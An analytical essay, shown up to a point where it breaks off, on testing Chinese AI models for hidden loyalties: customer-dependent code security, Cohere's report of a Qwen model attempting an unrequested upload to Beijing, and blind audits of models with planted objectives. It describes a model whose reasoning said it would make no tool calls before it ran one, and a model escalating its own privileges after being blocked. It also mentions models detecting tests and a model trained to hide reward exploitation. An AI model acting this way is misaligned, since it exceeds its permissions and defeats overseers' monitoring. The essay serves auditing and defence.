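If Huawei or DeepSeek had built in a hidden loyalty, what the inspectors could have found would have depended on how the company hid it.

| What the supplier did | HCSEC, with source code | CAISI, with the weights and a set of test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Added an obvious feature, such as a master password or a strong political slant | Good chance of finding it, if Huawei had sent that part of the code | Good chance, if the tests covered the subject and language |
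| Disguised the feature as a mistake | Might find and repair it without learning the motive | Might measure a general weakness without learning the motive |
| Tied the behaviour to a rare trigger | Could see the rule by reading the right lines | Would see it only if a question happened to contain the trigger |
| Supplied customers with a different product | Could not rule this out without binary equivalence | Could rule it out for downloaded weights, but not for an online service |

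A rare trigger shows the difference most clearly. An inspector can find its rule in source code without setting it off, whereas someone testing a model has to provoke the behaviour. If it occurs on one prompt in 100,000 and a tester sends 10,000 prompts at random, the chance of seeing it even once is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 10%

and one odd answer in 10,000 would be easy to overlook. Testers can improve their chances by sending the same request in the name of different customers and comparing the answers, as private researchers have done with Chinese coding models.

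A model might also behave well because it recognises a test. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the research group Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can tell when someone is evaluating them. American models can do this too, so the ability is not a sign of disloyalty, but it makes a good test result less reassuring.

CAISI had one advantage over HCSEC, which is that anyone can hash a downloaded model file and check that the result matches the hash of the file CAISI tested. This takes minutes, while HCSEC needed years to establish the same thing for a handful of Huawei products. The assurance no longer holds once a company adapts the model, as Airbnb did with Qwen.

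A model's weights correspond to Huawei's binary, not to its source code. The closest equivalent to source code would be the training data and the programs that processed it, and inspectors would need the developer's training records to connect these to the finished model. CAISI had the weights, so it could have examined the models' internal activity, but its published results for DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking come from the models' answers.

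### Excluding a supplier without proof

Britain eventually decided to remove Huawei from its 5G networks by 2027 because of American sanctions, not because HCSEC had found a backdoor. The United States tightened the sanctions in May 2020, when Huawei was already replacing American components in its products. The NCSC feared that it and HCSEC could no longer give enough assurance about some of the redesigned products, and in July it advised operators to stop buying them.

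Governments also acted against DeepSeek without waiting for an inspection. Within weeks of R1's release in January 2025, Taiwan and Australia told their agencies to stop using DeepSeek's products, nearly eight months before CAISI published its results. Taiwan's digital ministry cited the risk of data leaks, which is a sound reason to avoid DeepSeek's app but not to avoid running its weights on a customer's own isolated computers.

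A government that excludes a supplier does not have to prove what the supplier intended, but exclusion becomes expensive once the product is in wide use. The House committees recall that the House Intelligence Committee warned against Huawei in 2012, but that American carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying its equipment because it was cheap and worked. Removing that equipment, they say, cost taxpayers billions of dollars. Their recommendations on AI include building an American alternative and finding out which Chinese models are already in use.

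## Chinese coding models that write weaker code for some customers

CAISI's published tests measured how secure Chinese models are in general, not whether they do worse work for particular customers. Three security companies have tested coding models for that difference. CrowdStrike published its results in November 2025, Booz Allen in June 2026 and Hirundo in October 2026, and all reported less secure code for some customers whom Beijing opposes. Their evidence is weaker than the headlines suggest, and it does not show that any developer intended the difference.

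### Changing one phrase at a time

All three companies gave a model the same coding task with different notes about who the code was for. If only the note changes and the code is reliably worse for one customer, the note must be the reason. The tester has to repeat each request many times because a language model's output is partly random, and the same request may produce safe code on one attempt and unsafe code on the next. The method needs no access to the weights, so it also works on closed models, but the tester has to guess which customers to try.

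CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes the largest of the three tests. The company ran the downloaded weights of DeepSeek-R1 and gave the model 50 coding tasks in areas such as databases, web development and cryptography. It put phrases such as "for a cybersecurity company" or "based in Taiwan" into the system prompt. There were 121 combinations of phrases, including one with nothing added, and CrowdStrike tried each combination five times on each task:

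121 × 50 × 5 = 30,250 tests

When nothing was added to the prompt, 19% of the answers had serious vulnerabilities. The share rose to 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike also reports significantly less secure code for Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China, and for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans.

The model refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong. Sometimes its reasoning log contained a plan for the whole program, but its reply was only a refusal. CrowdStrike had not added a filter to the model, so the refusals came from the model itself.

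Another language model judged the code, scoring each answer from 1 (very secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person scored 85 of the answers as a check, and the judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. Random mistakes by the judge would tend to hide a gap between customers, but the judge would create a false gap if it scored code more harshly for mentioning Tibet. The 85 answers, spread over 121 combinations, are too few to rule this out.

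### Relative and absolute differences

CrowdStrike calls the Tibet result an increase of "almost 50%". The share of vulnerable programs rose from 19% to 27.2%, a relative increase of 43%. The absolute increase is 8.2 percentage points, or about eight more vulnerable programs in every hundred. Relative figures can make small changes look large, since a rise from 1% to 2% is an increase of 100%.

The comparison also changes both the kind of system and the place at once. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes figures from *The Washington Post*'s September 2025 report on the research. Code for industrial control systems had flaws in 22.8% of cases when no place was named. If this number comes from the same tests, naming Tibet raised the rate by only 4.4 points.

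Booz Allen's *What’s in America’s Code?* (2026) tested whether AI models write more vulnerable code when the prompt describes the customer as a US federal agency. The firm, a large contractor to the US government, ran more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese models (Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro) and one American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The report gives its main result only as relative changes in an overall vulnerability score. Qwen3-Coder's score rose by 130%, two other Chinese models' scores rose by 20% and 5%, Kimi's stayed the same, and Claude's fell by 18%. Booz Allen summarises this as three of the four Chinese models writing more vulnerable code, but a 5% rise in such a score could easily be noise.

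The evidence is thinner than the number of trials suggests. Booz Allen reports in its technical appendix that it made 3,389 runs but, because of refusals, scored only 1,016 for vulnerabilities. Spread evenly over five models and 27 customer phrases, that would be about 7.5 programs for each combination. Booz Allen repeated its key tests up to 15 times, so some groups were larger, but a few bad programs could still change a group's average substantially. Refusals can also distort the comparison if a model refuses different tasks for different customers, because the scored programs are then no longer comparable.

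### Attacking the finished apps

Hirundo's test is the most convincing of the three, because it changed less and measured the result more directly. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) describes how Hirundo repeatedly asked a small version of Qwen3-Coder to build the same web service, changing only the customer's name in the system prompt. The service let users sign up, log in and store a private secret. Hirundo then ran each app and attacked it with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public set of tests from ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar. An app counted as hackable if at least one attack worked, so the result did not depend on anyone's opinion of the code.

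Apps that Qwen3-Coder wrote for "a US defense contractor" were 19% more likely to be hackable than those for "a Chinese defense contractor". The Japanese security writer 三村 (2026) gives the absolute rates as 70% and 59% in *中国AlibabaのAI「Qwen3-Coder」、米防衛企業向けと指定すると生成アプリの70％でサイバー攻撃が成立*. This 11-point gap is larger than CrowdStrike's, although the relative increase is less than half as large.

Each group had 190 apps, so luck could account for some of this gap. The usual way to express the uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that, over many repeated experiments, 95% of such ranges would contain the true value. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is

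√(0.70 × 0.30 / 190 + 0.59 × 0.41 / 190) ≈ 0.049

and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 9.6 points. The true gap could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 21 points. If the customer's name made no difference, a gap this large in one direction or the other would appear about once in 40 experiments.

The same calculation works for CrowdStrike's figures, since each combination of phrases had 250 answers.

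| Study and comparison | Rates | Absolute gap | Relative gap | 95% interval for the absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luria: Chinese and US defence contractors | 59% and 70% | 11 points | 19% | 1 to 21 points |
| CrowdStrike: no customer, and a control system in Tibet | 19% and 27.2% | 8.2 points | 43% | 1 to 16 points |
| CrowdStrike: a control system with no place named, and one in Tibet | 22.8% and 27.2% | 4.4 points | 19% | −3 to 12 points |

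These intervals are approximate because they treat every program as independent, even though five answers to the same task tend to resemble each other. Hirundo tested only one task, which avoids mixing easy and hard tasks, but its result may not hold for other kinds of software.

Hirundo also counted every app that ran. BaxBench's rankings include only apps that pass a full functional test, and Luria writes that this rule would have excluded most of the apps produced by such a small model. Hirundo's choice is defensible, but many of the apps in the comparison were partly broken, and a company might not have deployed them.

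### What many comparisons do to the results

A result that luck would produce once in 40 experiments is less impressive if the researchers made many comparisons and reported the most striking. Hirundo had four kinds of customer: the American and Chinese contractors, a Hong Kong democracy group, and neutral customers. That makes six pairs. It also had two measures, whether an app was hackable and whether any logged-in user could read everyone else's secrets, so there were twelve possible comparisons. If the customer never mattered, the chance that at least one of twelve independent tests would pass the usual 5% threshold is

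1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 46%

The true chance is somewhat lower because the comparisons overlap. The Bonferroni correction, a common safeguard, divides the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05 / 12, or about 0.004. Hirundo's main result has a p-value of about 0.024, which would be too high even with only three tests. No correction would be necessary if Hirundo had chosen this one comparison before seeing any results.

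Hirundo's three main claims do not all use the same comparison. The first compares how hackable the apps were for the American contractor and the Chinese one. The second is that leaked secrets were 28% more common in apps for the Hong Kong group. The third is that, with an added instruction to write secure code, apps for the American contractor were 27% more likely to be hackable than apps for neutral customers. Booz Allen's claim was about American and neutral customers without that instruction. Hirundo built 380 neutral apps that could have tested this claim directly, but its headline findings do not include the result.

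The third claim also has the smallest groups, with 70 apps for the American contractor and 70 for each of two neutral prompts. If half of the neutral apps were hackable, a 27% relative increase would bring the contractor's rate to 63.5%. The confidence interval for the gap would then run from just below zero to about 28 points, so the data would be compatible with no effect. It would also be unsurprising if the security instruction did little for anyone. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested a similar instruction on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the share of vulnerable programs fell only from 64.8% to 60.8%.

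CrowdStrike had 120 combinations to compare with its baseline. If none of the phrases mattered, about two combinations would still show a rise as large as the one for Tibet by chance. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected the company of picking out its worst cases, since it gave an exact rate for one very specific scenario and none for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in general. CrowdStrike may have better evidence than it published, because each place appeared with many kinds of organisation and the combined Tibet results would be a much larger sample. But the company does not give those totals or say whether it corrected for the number of comparisons.

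### Sabotage, side effect or unusual prompt

If the gaps are real, a developer might have trained the model to write worse code for certain customers, which would be a hidden loyalty in the full sense. None of the three companies has shown this. CrowdStrike considers it unlikely, and Booz Allen writes that "we do not have proof" that anyone introduced the flaws on purpose.

Sabotage also fits the numbers poorly. In Hirundo's test, 59% of the apps for the Chinese contractor were hackable, so a Chinese agency behind this would have left its own country's contractors almost as exposed as American ones. Any competent attacker could use the flaws, as with Huawei's. Still, a saboteur might value a small increase in ordinary mistakes because it would be easy to deny.

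CrowdStrike favors the explanation that the gap is a side effect of political training. To comply with Chinese law, developers train their models to avoid or condemn certain subjects. A model might learn to associate the words "Falun Gong" with bad things in general, and then behave badly in other ways when they appear in a prompt. CrowdStrike compares this to emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow area makes it misbehave in unrelated ones. There is good evidence that the political training is in the weights themselves. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* cites a study that found DeepSeek-R1 censored its answers even when researchers ran it on their own machines.

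The explanation that political training worsens code as a by-product works better for Tibet than for an American defence contractor, which is not a forbidden subject. In Booz Allen's results, Kimi refused politically sensitive requests about as often as the other Chinese models, yet its code did not get worse for the US agency. This suggests that political training does not always worsen code, if it does so at all.

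Ordinary safety training could have a similar effect. In one of Booz Allen's tests, MiniMax's reasoning included a statement that its rules forbade helping with military systems, but the model still wrote the code, with more faults than usual. An American model with a rule against weapons work might do the same. In CrowdStrike's tests, code written for the Islamic State was flawed most often, at 42.1%, and the model refused 61% of requests for that group. Western developers also train their models to refuse the Islamic State, so safety training may explain these flaws better than Beijing's interests do.

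The *Post* also suggests uneven training data as a possible cause. If the public code that mentions Tibet is lower in quality, a model may imitate it when a prompt mentions Tibet. Western models trained on the same code should then show a similar gap.

Finally, any unusual detail in a prompt might make a model write worse code, regardless of where the model was developed. Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B purely technical problems, along with irrelevant descriptions of the user's nationality, gender and experience. Across more than 35,000 programs, Gemini's share of correct solutions fell by 1.5 percentage points on average with the descriptions, while GPT-OSS's rose by 3.4 to 5.7 points. The descriptions had no consistent effect on security. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025)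 found that all ten models it tested wrote more vulnerable code when the request was badly specified. The share of programs with one type of error-handling flaw rose from 23% to 59%. But naming a customer does not make a request less complete, so this finding only loosely supports the idea that any unusual detail can worsen a model's code.

*SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) gave seven models, including DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, the same nine kinds of task with and without naming one of eight American infrastructure sectors as the setting. Scanners flagged 14.0% of programs with no sector named, 12.0% for defence and 11.5% for government. None of the eight sectors differed detectably from the neutral prompts, and two placebo settings, online shopping and online education, gave about the same rate as the eight sectors. This makes it less likely that a serious-sounding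 customer alone makes models write weaker code. However, the study pooled all its models and did not vary the customer's country, so it could have missed an effect specific to Chinese models. It could reliably detect only gaps of about nine percentage points or more.

The right controls would separate these explanations, and each company had some of them.

| Control | What it tests | CrowdStrike | Booz Allen | Luria |
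|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same phrases given to Western models | Whether the effect is specific to Chinese models | Yes, but printed vulnerability rates only without added phrases | One model, Claude | No |
| A harmless customer, such as a football fan club | Whether any added detail has an effect | In a follow-up test | Yes, four of them | Yes |
| A group that Western developers also shun | Whether reluctance in general spoils code | Islamic State | Islamic State | No |
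| The same kind of customer in China and elsewhere | Whether nationality matters or the type of work | No customer in mainland China | Yes | Yes |

Booz Allen had the widest range of controls but scored too few programs to make full use of them. Some of its tests also used longer customer descriptions that differed in more than nationality. The American description included promises of rigorous security reviews and compliance with federal standards, while the neutral one had nothing about security.

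Results from one American model do not represent all American models. Claude's code improved for the US agency, but Gemini and GPT-OSS moved in opposite directions when Gupta and colleagues described the user. None of the companies reported results for a contractor from a country that has no dispute with China, such as Brazil. If Qwen3-Coder also wrote weaker apps for Brazilians than for Chinese customers, the reason might be that it was trained on more good code from Chinese settings, rather than a bias against Beijing's opponents.

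Researchers have already used a better design to test political answers. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) gave 46 models from 28 developers 32 questions on topics sensitive in China and 32 matched questions on other subjects. The difference between the two sets appeared mainly in the Chinese models. A similar test of code security, with attacks on running apps that the models wrote, would show whether differences in security also appear mainly in the Chinese models.

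### Whether changing the weights located the cause

Hirundo goes further than the others, saying it has proved that the vulnerability is in the weights and that removing the model's political alignment fixes it. The company produced a "Westernized" Qwen3-Coder using what it calls behavioural unlearning, further training meant to erase a disposition. It repeated the whole experiment on this version and found that all three gaps had disappeared. On ten other coding tasks, the new version produced working apps as often as the original.

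The first part of the claim is true but doesn't help identify the cause. Hirundo ran the model on its own, so everything the model wrote came from the weights, the prompt and chance. That would be true whether the cause was deliberate sabotage, a side effect of censorship or a general sensitivity to odd prompts. CrowdStrike had also run downloaded weights. The finding matters for buyers who think hosting a model themselves is enough protection. A company can block a program's outgoing connections, which would stop something like the Qwen model's attempted upload to Beijing, but a flaw in the code would still be present wherever the company installs it.

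To support the second part, Hirundo would have to show that the gap shrank by more than chance could explain. This is harder than showing that one version has a clear gap and the other doesn't, because both measurements are uncertain. Suppose the modified model's apps were hackable equally often for the American and Chinese contractors, at about 60% each. With 190 apps in each group, the gap would have shrunk by 11 points, with an interval from about −3 to 25. Because that interval includes zero, even a result showing no remaining gap would not rule out that the modification did nothing.

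Gaps that researchers select for their size also tend to shrink when measured again, because chance usually contributed to that size. Hirundo could check for this by rerunning the original model with new random seeds. If the gap shrank with the weights unchanged, unlearning could not have caused that shrinkage.

The unlearning may also have changed more than the model's politics, since almost any extra training might make a model less sensitive to the customer's name. A fair control would be a third version that had unlearned something irrelevant, such as a preference for a football team, with the same amount of training. If its gap also closed, the political alignment would not be the cause. Closing the gap also doesn't necessarily make the code safer, because a model that wrote equally bad apps for everyone would show no gap.

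A more precise experiment could build on *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), which identified a pattern of internal activity linked to agreement with the Chinese government in a DeepSeek model and in Qwen3. Its experiments turned the pattern up and down in small steps and measured how answers to 30 political questions changed. Someone could do the same while the model wrote apps for different customers. If the security gap changed in step with the political answers, that would be much better evidence that one causes the other, though it still wouldn't show that a developer wanted weak code.

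### Replications, replies and commercial interests

The one published attempt to repeat CrowdStrike's result failed. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code* describes several experiments by Aditya Singh and a colleague writing as gersonkroiz. They tried two of CrowdStrike's phrases and a control on 20 tasks, five times each, and saw no noticeable difference in how vulnerable the code was. They got the same result when they used simpler yes-or-no questions about each flaw, and when they used a scanner instead of an AI judge to grade a separate set of 282 tasks.

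This is weaker evidence against CrowdStrike's finding than it looks. With 100 answers per phrase, a test would miss a true rise from 19% to 27.2% about seven times in ten. The judge also rated 85% of the code as vulnerable even with no phrase added, which left little room for that rate to rise. The researchers say that CrowdStrike left out many details of its design and that they themselves have no background in security. Hirundo's study partly supports Booz Allen's finding about Qwen3-Coder, but it isn't a replication because it used a different comparison and a different measure.

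Neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek appears to have published a reply. Either company could help settle the matter by releasing the relevant training data or by running the same tests on versions of its models from before the political training.

All three companies have something to sell. CrowdStrike sells security software. Booz Allen recommends banning untrusted models from government work and advertises its own ability to test them. Hirundo produced the modified Qwen3-Coder that, by its own account, solves the problem. These interests give the companies a reason to publish the most alarming comparison and leave out the dull ones, though they don't make the measurements wrong. An independent group could guard against selective reporting by announcing its comparisons in advance and publishing every result.

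Such a group would need larger samples. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 59% and 70%, it would need about 290 apps per customer for a single comparison, or roughly 500 if it corrected for making a dozen comparisons. Detecting a difference between 19% and 22% would take about 2,800 programs per customer. A script can generate and attack that many apps without human help, so a government or a large company could afford the test. A supplier could try to escape notice by keeping the gap even smaller, but it would then gain less from each customer.

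## The Qwen model that tried to upload a file to Beijing

Flawed code, which Qwen3-Coder may write for some customers, can hurt a company only once someone runs it. AI agents also run commands themselves, so a disloyal model could do harm more directly. On 26 October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that another Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, had tried to send a file from a test machine to a storage address in Beijing. The incident is good evidence that the model sometimes takes unsafe actions nobody asked for, but weak evidence that it serves Alibaba or the Chinese government.

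Alibaba released the model's weights in August 2026 to preview the design of its next model family, Qwen4. The model uses only 6 billion of its 125 billion weights at a time (Willison, 2026, *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*), which makes it fast for its size. By late October, people had downloaded it from Hugging Face more than three million times (Cornelißen, 2026, *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*).

### What happened in the sandbox

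Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* argues that data can leave a company even when it runs downloaded weights on its own servers. Cohere ran the Qwen model in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet connection, and tested it on CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark that gives AI agents the work of a security analyst. The task was to write a rule that detects a common attack in which an intruder downloads a script with curl, a standard file-transfer program, and runs it.

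Instead of writing the rule, the model listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer programs the machine had, and read its settings for looking up internet addresses. It then used curl to try to send a test string to a storage bucket on Alibaba Cloud in Beijing and checked whether the upload had worked, according to Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*. Franzen (2026), in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'*, points out that the upload contained only the test string and none of the information the model had just collected.

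The sandbox blocked the connection. When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct rule. Cohere puts the rate of such behaviour at fewer than one call in 100,000 across its tests.

### Reasoning that did not match the action

Like many recent models, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next writes out its reasoning before it acts, and some companies monitor such reasoning for signs of trouble. Just before the upload, the model wrote that it would make no tool calls, meaning it would run no commands. *加國 Cohere 揭露：阿里巴巴 AI 模型曾嘗試連線北京伺服器 引發資安疑慮* (林, 2026) reports that Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, found this the most disturbing part, because someone monitoring the reasoning would have had no warning.

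Grok 4's reasoning log revealed searches that its final answer gave no sign of, whereas the Qwen model's log was misleading. A model's written reasoning makes some actions more likely, but nothing in the software forces the model to do what it has written. The contradiction between the Qwen model's reasoning and its actions could be a sign of concealment. Confusion seems more likely, because the same reasoning referred to an earlier conversation that had never taken place, according to a report in The Register that Cornelißen cites.

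Cohere advises that "a reasoning trace is not a security boundary". A monitor that checked the commands themselves would have caught the upload. Cohere noticed the attempt only because it could see the calls the sandbox had blocked.

### Where the upload was aimed

Wes (2026), in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, separates four claims: that the model tried to upload something, where it tried to send it, whether data left, and whether anyone intended it. The attempt is fairly well documented. Cohere has published the model's output from the incident, although that output ends before the command's result, and Cohere is the only source. No data left the sandbox. On an ordinary laptop the request could have reached Alibaba Cloud, but the destination bucket may not have existed. VentureBeat queried the address on the day of the announcement and got a response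 that there was no such bucket, though it may have existed when Cohere ran its test. Cohere has not established who controlled it, if anyone did.

A missing bucket makes it less likely that anyone was collecting the uploads, but the behaviour is still unsafe. Cloud customers choose their own bucket names, so if a model tends to invent a particular unused name, a stranger could register it and wait for uploads.

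Three days after Cohere's report, the security company Check Point published *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), which tested whether the model had a fixed destination. The researchers cut the recorded output just after the test string, where the model was about to write the address, and had the model continue from there 64 times. The continuations contained 52 different destinations. Some looked like machines on a local network, and others were not valid addresses.

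The replays produced 52 different destinations, so no single one can have appeared more than 13 times. A model trained to send data to one collection point should have repeated that address much more often, especially since the replays began with the same text as the original upload and so included any trigger that text contained. Cohere's own experiments produced a similar mixture. An Alibaba Cloud host was the most common destination, but Cornelißen reports that a set of 64 generated addresses also included Amazon hosts, Microsoft hosts and placeholders.

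### Why the replays cannot give a rate

The chance that the model uploads something to Beijing is the product of two probabilities:

P(upload to Beijing) = P(begins an upload) × P(aims at Beijing, having begun)

Check Point's 64 replays measure only how the model chooses an address, not how often it attempts an upload, because every replay starts after the model has begun the command. A model that begins such a command in one run out of a hundred would produce the same replay results as one that does so in one run out of a billion, if both choose addresses in the same way.

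The various experiments started at different points, which limits what each can measure.

| Experiment | Where it started | Result | What it can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere's ordinary tests | The task itself | Fewer than one such call in 100,000 | How often the behaviour occurs |
| Cohere's completions | Partway through a command | 23% to 36% aimed at an address that gives cloud servers their access keys | What follows once a command has begun |
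| Check Point's replays | Just before the address | 52 destinations in 64 replays | Where the model aims once it is uploading |
| Check Point's earlier starting point | While the model was checking for transfer programs | Listing curl and another program, wget, in a different order changed how often a curl network command followed | How much small changes in wording affect the next step |

Wes notes that Check Point acknowledges this limit. Some of Cohere's figures need the same caution. Constantin reports that Cohere added to the unfinished command an option that saves a download to disk. The share of completions containing a web address then rose from 4% to 92%, and the share containing a host on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%. A command to save a download needs an address, so the first increase is hardly surprising, and it explains most of the second. If every watchlist host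 was part of a web address, about 12% of the completions with an address contained such a host before the change (0.5 / 4) and 25% did after it (23 / 92). That share doubled, while the share among all completions rose 46-fold.

The access-key result is more worrying for anyone running the model on a cloud server, because stolen keys can give access to other parts of a company's systems. Cohere interprets the result as an attempt to obtain credentials. It is weak evidence about loyalty, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft all use this address and any attacker would want the keys.

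### How many runs it takes to see a rare behaviour

The calculation that gave a 10% chance of catching a one-in-100,000 behaviour with 10,000 prompts gives only a 63% chance with 100,000 runs. To have a 95% chance, a tester needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1/100,000) ≈ 299,572

or about 300,000 runs. A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the probability. At one run a minute, 300,000 runs would take a single machine about seven months, but a hundred machines could finish in just over two days.

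Cohere's normal re-run is therefore no evidence that the upload was a one-off. If the model attempted an upload in one run out of 100,000, a single re-run would look normal 99.999% of the time. Even after 64 new runs without an upload, the true rate could still be as high as 4.6% at the same 95% confidence level.

A single observation also gives only a rough estimate of a rare event's rate. If Cohere had seen one upload in exactly 100,000 calls, the 95% confidence interval would run from about one in 4 million to one in 18,000. Cohere warns that a service making 10 million agent calls a week could see up to 100 such attempts. That figure uses Cohere's upper limit of one in 100,000 and assumes that the service's work resembles Cohere's tests. If the behaviour arises mainly in tasks about curl, most companies would see far fewer attempts, and a company that writes detection rules all day might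 see more.

Comparing models takes even more runs. Suppose Qwen3.8-Flash-Next attempts an upload once in 100,000 runs and a rival never does. With equal numbers of runs, a tester would need to see at least six attempts by Qwen and none by the rival for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The tester would need about 790,000 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of getting that result.

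A tester who has the weights needs fewer runs to estimate how often the model will begin a command. The tester can stop each run at the point where a command could begin, use the model's next-token probabilities to calculate how likely it is to begin one, and average the results across runs. But the estimate will be too low if the danger comes mainly from unusual runs that the sample misses, such as one in which the model has invented an earlier conversation.

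### Did anyone intend it?

Cohere says it cannot tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. Many developers who commented on the report thought it was an accident, and Franzen quotes several of them. Adam Karvonen, a researcher at Truthful AI, called the report "overblown" and guessed that the upload was a training artifact, since the task was about curl and the model had, in a rare instance, issued a curl command. Another critic, who writes detection rules for a living, argued that running a harmless version of an attack is a normal way to check a rule. The developer Eugene Cheah asked whether people would be equally suspicious of a Cohere model that produced code pointing back to Cohere's training environment.

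Cheah's comparison suggests a plausible mechanism. Developers train agents on practice tasks in sandboxes, and Alibaba would naturally run its sandboxes on its own cloud. A model that had often saved files to Alibaba's storage during training might occasionally do the same elsewhere. The idea that the model was testing its rule is less convincing. Franzen points out that the task did not call for an upload, and that the rule was meant to detect a download followed by execution. Someone testing such a rule would also have no reason to involve a server in Beijing.

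The upload looks more like an accident than a plan to collect data. The model had gathered information that a spy might have wanted, but it sent a meaningless string, and the destinations varied widely across replays. A collection scheme that ran less than once in 100,000 calls and often sent data to a made-up destination would also collect very little. Still, an intruder might well send a harmless string first to check that a channel works, and a supplier that wanted deniability might prefer behaviour that looks like a leftover from training.

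Cohere also observed behavior that suggests the model oversteps limits even when Alibaba has nothing to gain. In a separate offline test, the model tried to create a storage area in the machine's memory without the necessary permission. When the system blocked this, the model used a Linux feature to give itself administrator rights within a walled-off part of the system. This is a good reason to limit what the model may do, but it doesn't show whom, if anyone, the model might be serving.

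Cohere also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells its models to businesses and governments as a "sovereign AI" provider and competes with Qwen, as AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) notes. Cornelißen adds that Cohere used its post to call for government rules on where models come from, which would probably help Cohere. To its credit, Cohere said the behaviour was rare and released a script so that others could examine it. But it published no comparable results for its own models, American open-weight models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, or other Chinese models. Without such results, nobody can say whether Qwen is unusual. Cohere's co-founder Nick Frosst nevertheless said that Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting", a broad claim to base on one published incident involving one model.

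When a company is deciding what an agent may do, the motive for the attempted upload matters less than the agent's permissions. Wes recommends withholding broad authority from this model until someone investigates further, and Cornelißen advises blocking all outgoing connections except those a task needs, whichever model the agent uses. The motive matters more when the company is deciding whether to trust the supplier in other respects.

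Alibaba is in the best position to explain what happened, but it did not answer questions from VentureBeat or The Register and does not appear to have commented since. Its cloud records should show whether the bucket ever existed and who owned it, and a search of the model's training data could show whether the address appeared there. Finding the address in the logs of an ordinary training sandbox would strongly support the innocent explanation.

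## Blind audits of models with a planted objective

Nobody outside Alibaba knows why its model tried to upload a file to Beijing, so nobody can check whether outside investigators reached the right conclusion. A blind audit avoids this problem because one group of researchers gives a model a hidden objective, and another group, which does not know the objective, tries to find it. In two such audits since late 2025, the auditors correctly judged all five models in one audit but only one of five in the other. They did worst when the group that planted the objective worked hard to fool them.

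### Anthropic's audit of 2025

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, describes the best-known blind audit. The researchers trained a model to exploit reward models' mistakes wherever it could, and to conceal that it was doing so. A reward model is trained to predict the scores people would give a model's answers. Developers often use one in post-training because people cannot score every answer, but it makes systematic mistakes that the model in training can learn to exploit.

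The objective produced many small habits with no obvious connection, such as recommending bottled water too often. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists 52 such habits in a replica of the model. Similarly, an auditor looking for a general hidden loyalty might notice several odd answers without seeing what they had in common.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that looked for the objective found it. The team that failed had neither the weights nor the training data, like a customer who buys access to a closed model. One failure is too few to separate the effect of access from differences in skill between teams. But Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that when the company later gave the same task to an AI agent, interpretability tools and searches of the training data were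 key to success.

### Sparse autoencoders and searches of the training data

As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. A single activation, like a single weight, rarely means anything on its own. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that converts this list into a much longer list of "features", almost all of which are zero at any moment. In a standard design, if x is the list of activations, the autoencoder calculates

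features: f = max(0, Wx + b)

reconstruction: x̂ = Vf + c

Training adjusts W, b, V and c to make the following quantity as small as possible:

|x − x̂|² + λ × (sum of the features)

The first term grows when the features lose information about the activations, the second grows when many features are active at once, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Because only a few features can be active at once, each tends to respond to one recognisable subject. Researchers or another AI model then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

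An auditor can ask the model something harmless and see which labelled features become active, including some for subjects that the answer never mentions. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams in the 2025 audit used this technique among others. A feature indicates what subject the model is processing but not the model's objective, so the auditor still has to form a hypothesis and test it. Anthropic's agent did this with the bottled water, using interpretability tools to form the hypothesis and then confirming it by questioning the model.

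The other important tool was semantic search. It converts each passage of the training data into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to passages with similar meanings, then finds the passages closest to a query. An auditor who has noticed a strange behavior can use it to look for the documents that produced the behavior without guessing their exact wording. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can train a sparse autoencoder on it, but usually has no training data to search.

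### Automated investigators

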